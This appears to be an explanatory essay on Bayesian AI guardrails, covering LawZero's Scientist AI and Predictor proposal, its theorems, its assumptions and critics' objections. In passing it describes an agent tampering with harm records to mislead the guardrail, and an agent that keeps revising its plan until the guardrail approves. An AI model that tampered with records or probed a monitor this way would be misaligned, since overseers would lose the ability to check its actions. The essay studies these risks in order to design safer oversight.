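They give an example in which the evidence is ambiguous. One theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when the system will record harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds. If the agent tampers with the records, the observations start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. A low enough α would probably keep both theories in the set until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can veto the first attempt.

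### From the bound to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger system, called Scientist AI, that uses a posterior over theories. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help scientists with research, help build more capable AI safely, or act as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed actions and blocks those above a chosen threshold. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make it safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

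Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Most of them work at LawZero, an AI safety research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Their central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and its context and outputs a probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior over a vast collection of statements. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and could favour short programs.

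Before training, the developers would sort the data into two kinds. They would treat measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a website claimed that the Earth is flat, for example, the data would state only that the website made the claim. Whether the claim is true would be a separate, unobserved variable, which the Predictor would estimate by inferring what would best explain all the records. The aim is to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions.

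The training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who wants to predict a World Cup result correctly. He could predict that his own team will lose and then play badly. A Predictor rewarded when its announced forecasts came true might likewise learn to make them come true, so the design trains it only on a fixed set of past data.

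The guardrail uses the same Predictor to compare the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, but estimates a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which might not be true in a medical emergency.

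Unlike the earlier guardrail, this one uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average instead of the most cautious plausible theory. In the three-theory example, it would start from a risk of 0.87%, not 2% or 60%. A designer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but the theorem about the true theory staying plausible does not apply to an average.

### Epistemic caution

The Predictor can only approximate the posterior, and the most worrying errors are those in which it is sure of something that the posterior leaves in doubt. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define these errors with a number ρ between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a question if either

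- it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior gives less than 1 − ρ, or
- it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives more than ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it estimates a 4% risk of harm when the posterior probability is 12%. An estimate of 6% would not be a failure, even if the posterior probability were 60%, because 6% is not below the 5% threshold. Those same two numbers would be a failure with ρ = 0.2. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

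The proof that the Predictor has this property assumes that, with more training, the Predictor's answers get closer to the posterior's on all but a vanishing share of the questions people will ask it. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the two answers, so once the typical gap is smaller than that, failures can occur only among the vanishing share of exceptions.

Almost everything therefore depends on the assumption. It covers the questions the Predictor is asked in use, not just questions like those in the training data, so it already assumes good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A second result concerns statements whose truth follows from the data, such as a theorem the Predictor has not seen. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's verdicts of "true", "false" or "unknown" approach those of an ideal posterior. This result also assumes that training gets close to the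 best solution, not merely that one exists.

Bengio and colleagues add that the guarantee is "distributional", meaning that it holds on average over questions. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, which they compare to conditions in which a well-established scientific theory turns out to be wrong. If one question in a million produces a dangerous error, a system that submits a million unrelated questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one such error. An agent that keeps changing its plan until the guardrail approves might find one much sooner. The paper does not address adversarial questions.

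Epistemic caution also doesn't correct the posterior. The posterior gives the wrong answer about the cloudy tank 89% probability, and a Predictor that repeats this figure has made no error by this definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety results are relative to the posterior, and that the data may not be enough to reveal a particular danger.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

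The 2026 paper's main theorem is about a different risk, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors work together to cause harm. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, as judged by the exact posterior. The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training losses and states that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

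R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. The proof sums over the bands to show that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

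Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many errors in the same direction. They imagine a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C is modest because training never rewards harmful consequences and so does not directly select for dangerous Predictors.

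The figure's weak point is that it assumes errors are independent. The paper presents it only as an illustration, and the theorem does not rely on it. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. For example, reward models from the same pretrained base share mistakes. If a single false belief about mental health made the guardrail misjudge all 10,000 moments, and 1% of Predictors held that belief, R could be 1%, and the harm would not require a hidden plan. The paper excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation, but it is hard to tell whether that exclusion covers a false belief that training happens to favour. The appendix recognises a related problem, which is that dangerous errors may lie in directions where random networks vary a lot and so be much less rare.

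Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones at each level of loss. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but it could not prove the claim.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Many small risks, each below the threshold for a single answer, could add up to a large one, so the designer has to check or assume that they don't. The table separates what the proofs establish from what anyone has tried.

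| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The most cautious plausible theory bounds the true risk | Proved | The true theory is on the list, the posterior is exact and α is low enough |
| A guardrail based on this bound is useful | Tested on one simulated bandit, with mixed results | A correct prior and only 1,024 theories |
| The Predictor is rarely sure when the posterior is not | Proved from an assumption | Training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
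| Training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor | Proved only as a product of two unknown numbers | Both numbers are small |
| Developers can sort text into facts and claims | A list of requirements, with no finished algorithm | Few sorting errors |

LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

### Does Bayesian inference add anything?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian part of such proposals is useful. Critics argue that if the prior is the one implied by a neural network's architecture and random starting weights, the posterior resembles a very large ensemble of trained networks. If most networks that fit the tank photographs rely on sunshine, most of the posterior does too. Critics also ask why someone with a better prior wouldn't just train ordinary networks to follow it.

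Defenders reply that the posterior is meant to keep track of every plausible explanation, which ordinary networks often fail to do. They accept that a posterior with a neural-network prior would behave much like a large enough ensemble, but they see four possible advantages in an explicitly Bayesian method.

The first is the amount of computation required. A good approximation to the posterior might need a huge ensemble, and a Bayesian method might produce one with less computation. As with the samples in the grain-of-truth example, 100 independent networks that all predict no harm show only that the posterior risk is probably below about 3%. Critics accept this limit but doubt that it matters, because they expect odd hypotheses, such as "harm occurs whenever people would be confused", to dominate the estimate at very small probabilities. Even with a perfect posterior, these would keep the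 estimated risk above zero for any action complicated enough to need checking.

Defenders also hope that guarantees will be easier to prove for a Bayesian learner. The theorem about the true theory's posterior is one example, and training five networks and comparing their answers gives no comparable guarantee. But the theorem applies to an exact posterior. A neural network that approximates the posterior has its own tendencies, which can determine its answer wherever training has not brought it close to the exact posterior. The spurious patterns that critics expect in the prior could therefore appear in the approximation, even if the prior is a carefully chosen one over programs.

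A third possible advantage is the ability to evaluate unlikely plans without drawing a huge number of samples. A guardrail needs the probability of harm given that the agent carries out a plan, but a complicated plan may be extremely unlikely under the posterior. If the plan occurs in one of every million possible futures, a method that samples futures at random needs about a million samples to include it once. A method that can calculate the conditional probability directly avoids this problem. The Predictor is designed to estimate such probabilities, but nobody has shown that a trained version would do so well for plans unlike anything in its data.

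Finally, a Bayesian learner might have a prior that people can read and change. Critics agree that this would be valuable but attribute the value to readability. If developers could build readable models that predicted the world as well as the best AI systems, an ensemble of them would provide most of the benefit. As a first step that needs few resources, critics suggest adding a small Bayesian layer to an existing network. This layer could not represent uncertainty about distinctions that the network's features had already lost, as with the dogs and cats.

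The two sides also worry about different failures. Some critics doubt that a highly capable AI would cause a catastrophe by confusing sunshine with tanks. They worry more about a system that holds information that an action is harmful but does not report it. A posterior over theories does not solve that problem by itself. The Predictor is designed to help by expressing its intermediate reasoning as statements whose probabilities people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues say this is only a partial solution, since a network may hold information that it never puts into words.

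Defenders answer that a model of the world can be easier to trust than the agent it checks. Learning the rules of chess is much simpler than learning to play well, and a model of the rules may still be accurate in positions unfamiliar to the player. A verifier could use that model to prove that an opponent can't beat the player within a certain number of moves, which human testers could never establish by playing against the player. This is a good argument for separate world models, but it doesn't require them to be Bayesian.

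### Can a cautious guardrail approve anything?

A guardrail that checked actions against a million theories might never let an agent act, because at least one theory would predict disaster. The usual reply is that theories can differ in detail and still give the same answer to the question that matters. For a building chosen at random, any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a guardrail can allow an action without an exact theory of how the world works if all the plausible theories predict that the action is harmless.

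The reply works well for an average, which depends only on the total probability of the theories that predict harm. It works less well for the plausibility cut-off, which keeps or drops each theory separately. Suppose the designer splits theory A in the example into 900 more detailed versions, each with a posterior of 0.001 and the same low probability of harm. The average is still 0.0087. But B now ranks first, and C's posterior is a tenth of the combined total for B and C. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps B and C and drops every version of A. The bound rises from 2% to 60% only because the designer divided A more finely.

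Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds that need only partial theories as an open problem. People use partial theories when they imagine what could go wrong with a plan without first modeling the whole world. A bound for partial theories might treat all 900 versions of A as a single explanation of why the action is safe.

That would still leave theories that really disagree about the action. For example, a leading theory on which an action is safe can be given an exception that makes the action harmful today, like the date in "grue". Under a simplicity prior, only the exception's extra length makes the altered theory less probable than the original. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005. When the leading theory has nearly all the posterior, that cut-off keeps altered theories up to 14 bits longer than the leading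 one. If any of them predicts disaster, the guardrail rejects the action.

Raising α removes these exceptions but may also remove the true theory, and past data cannot distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Each demonstration would be new evidence against theories that predicted harm from it, so the guardrail could approve similar actions without a higher cut-off. If nobody can safely demonstrate an action, the designer would still have to choose between blocking it and trusting the prior.
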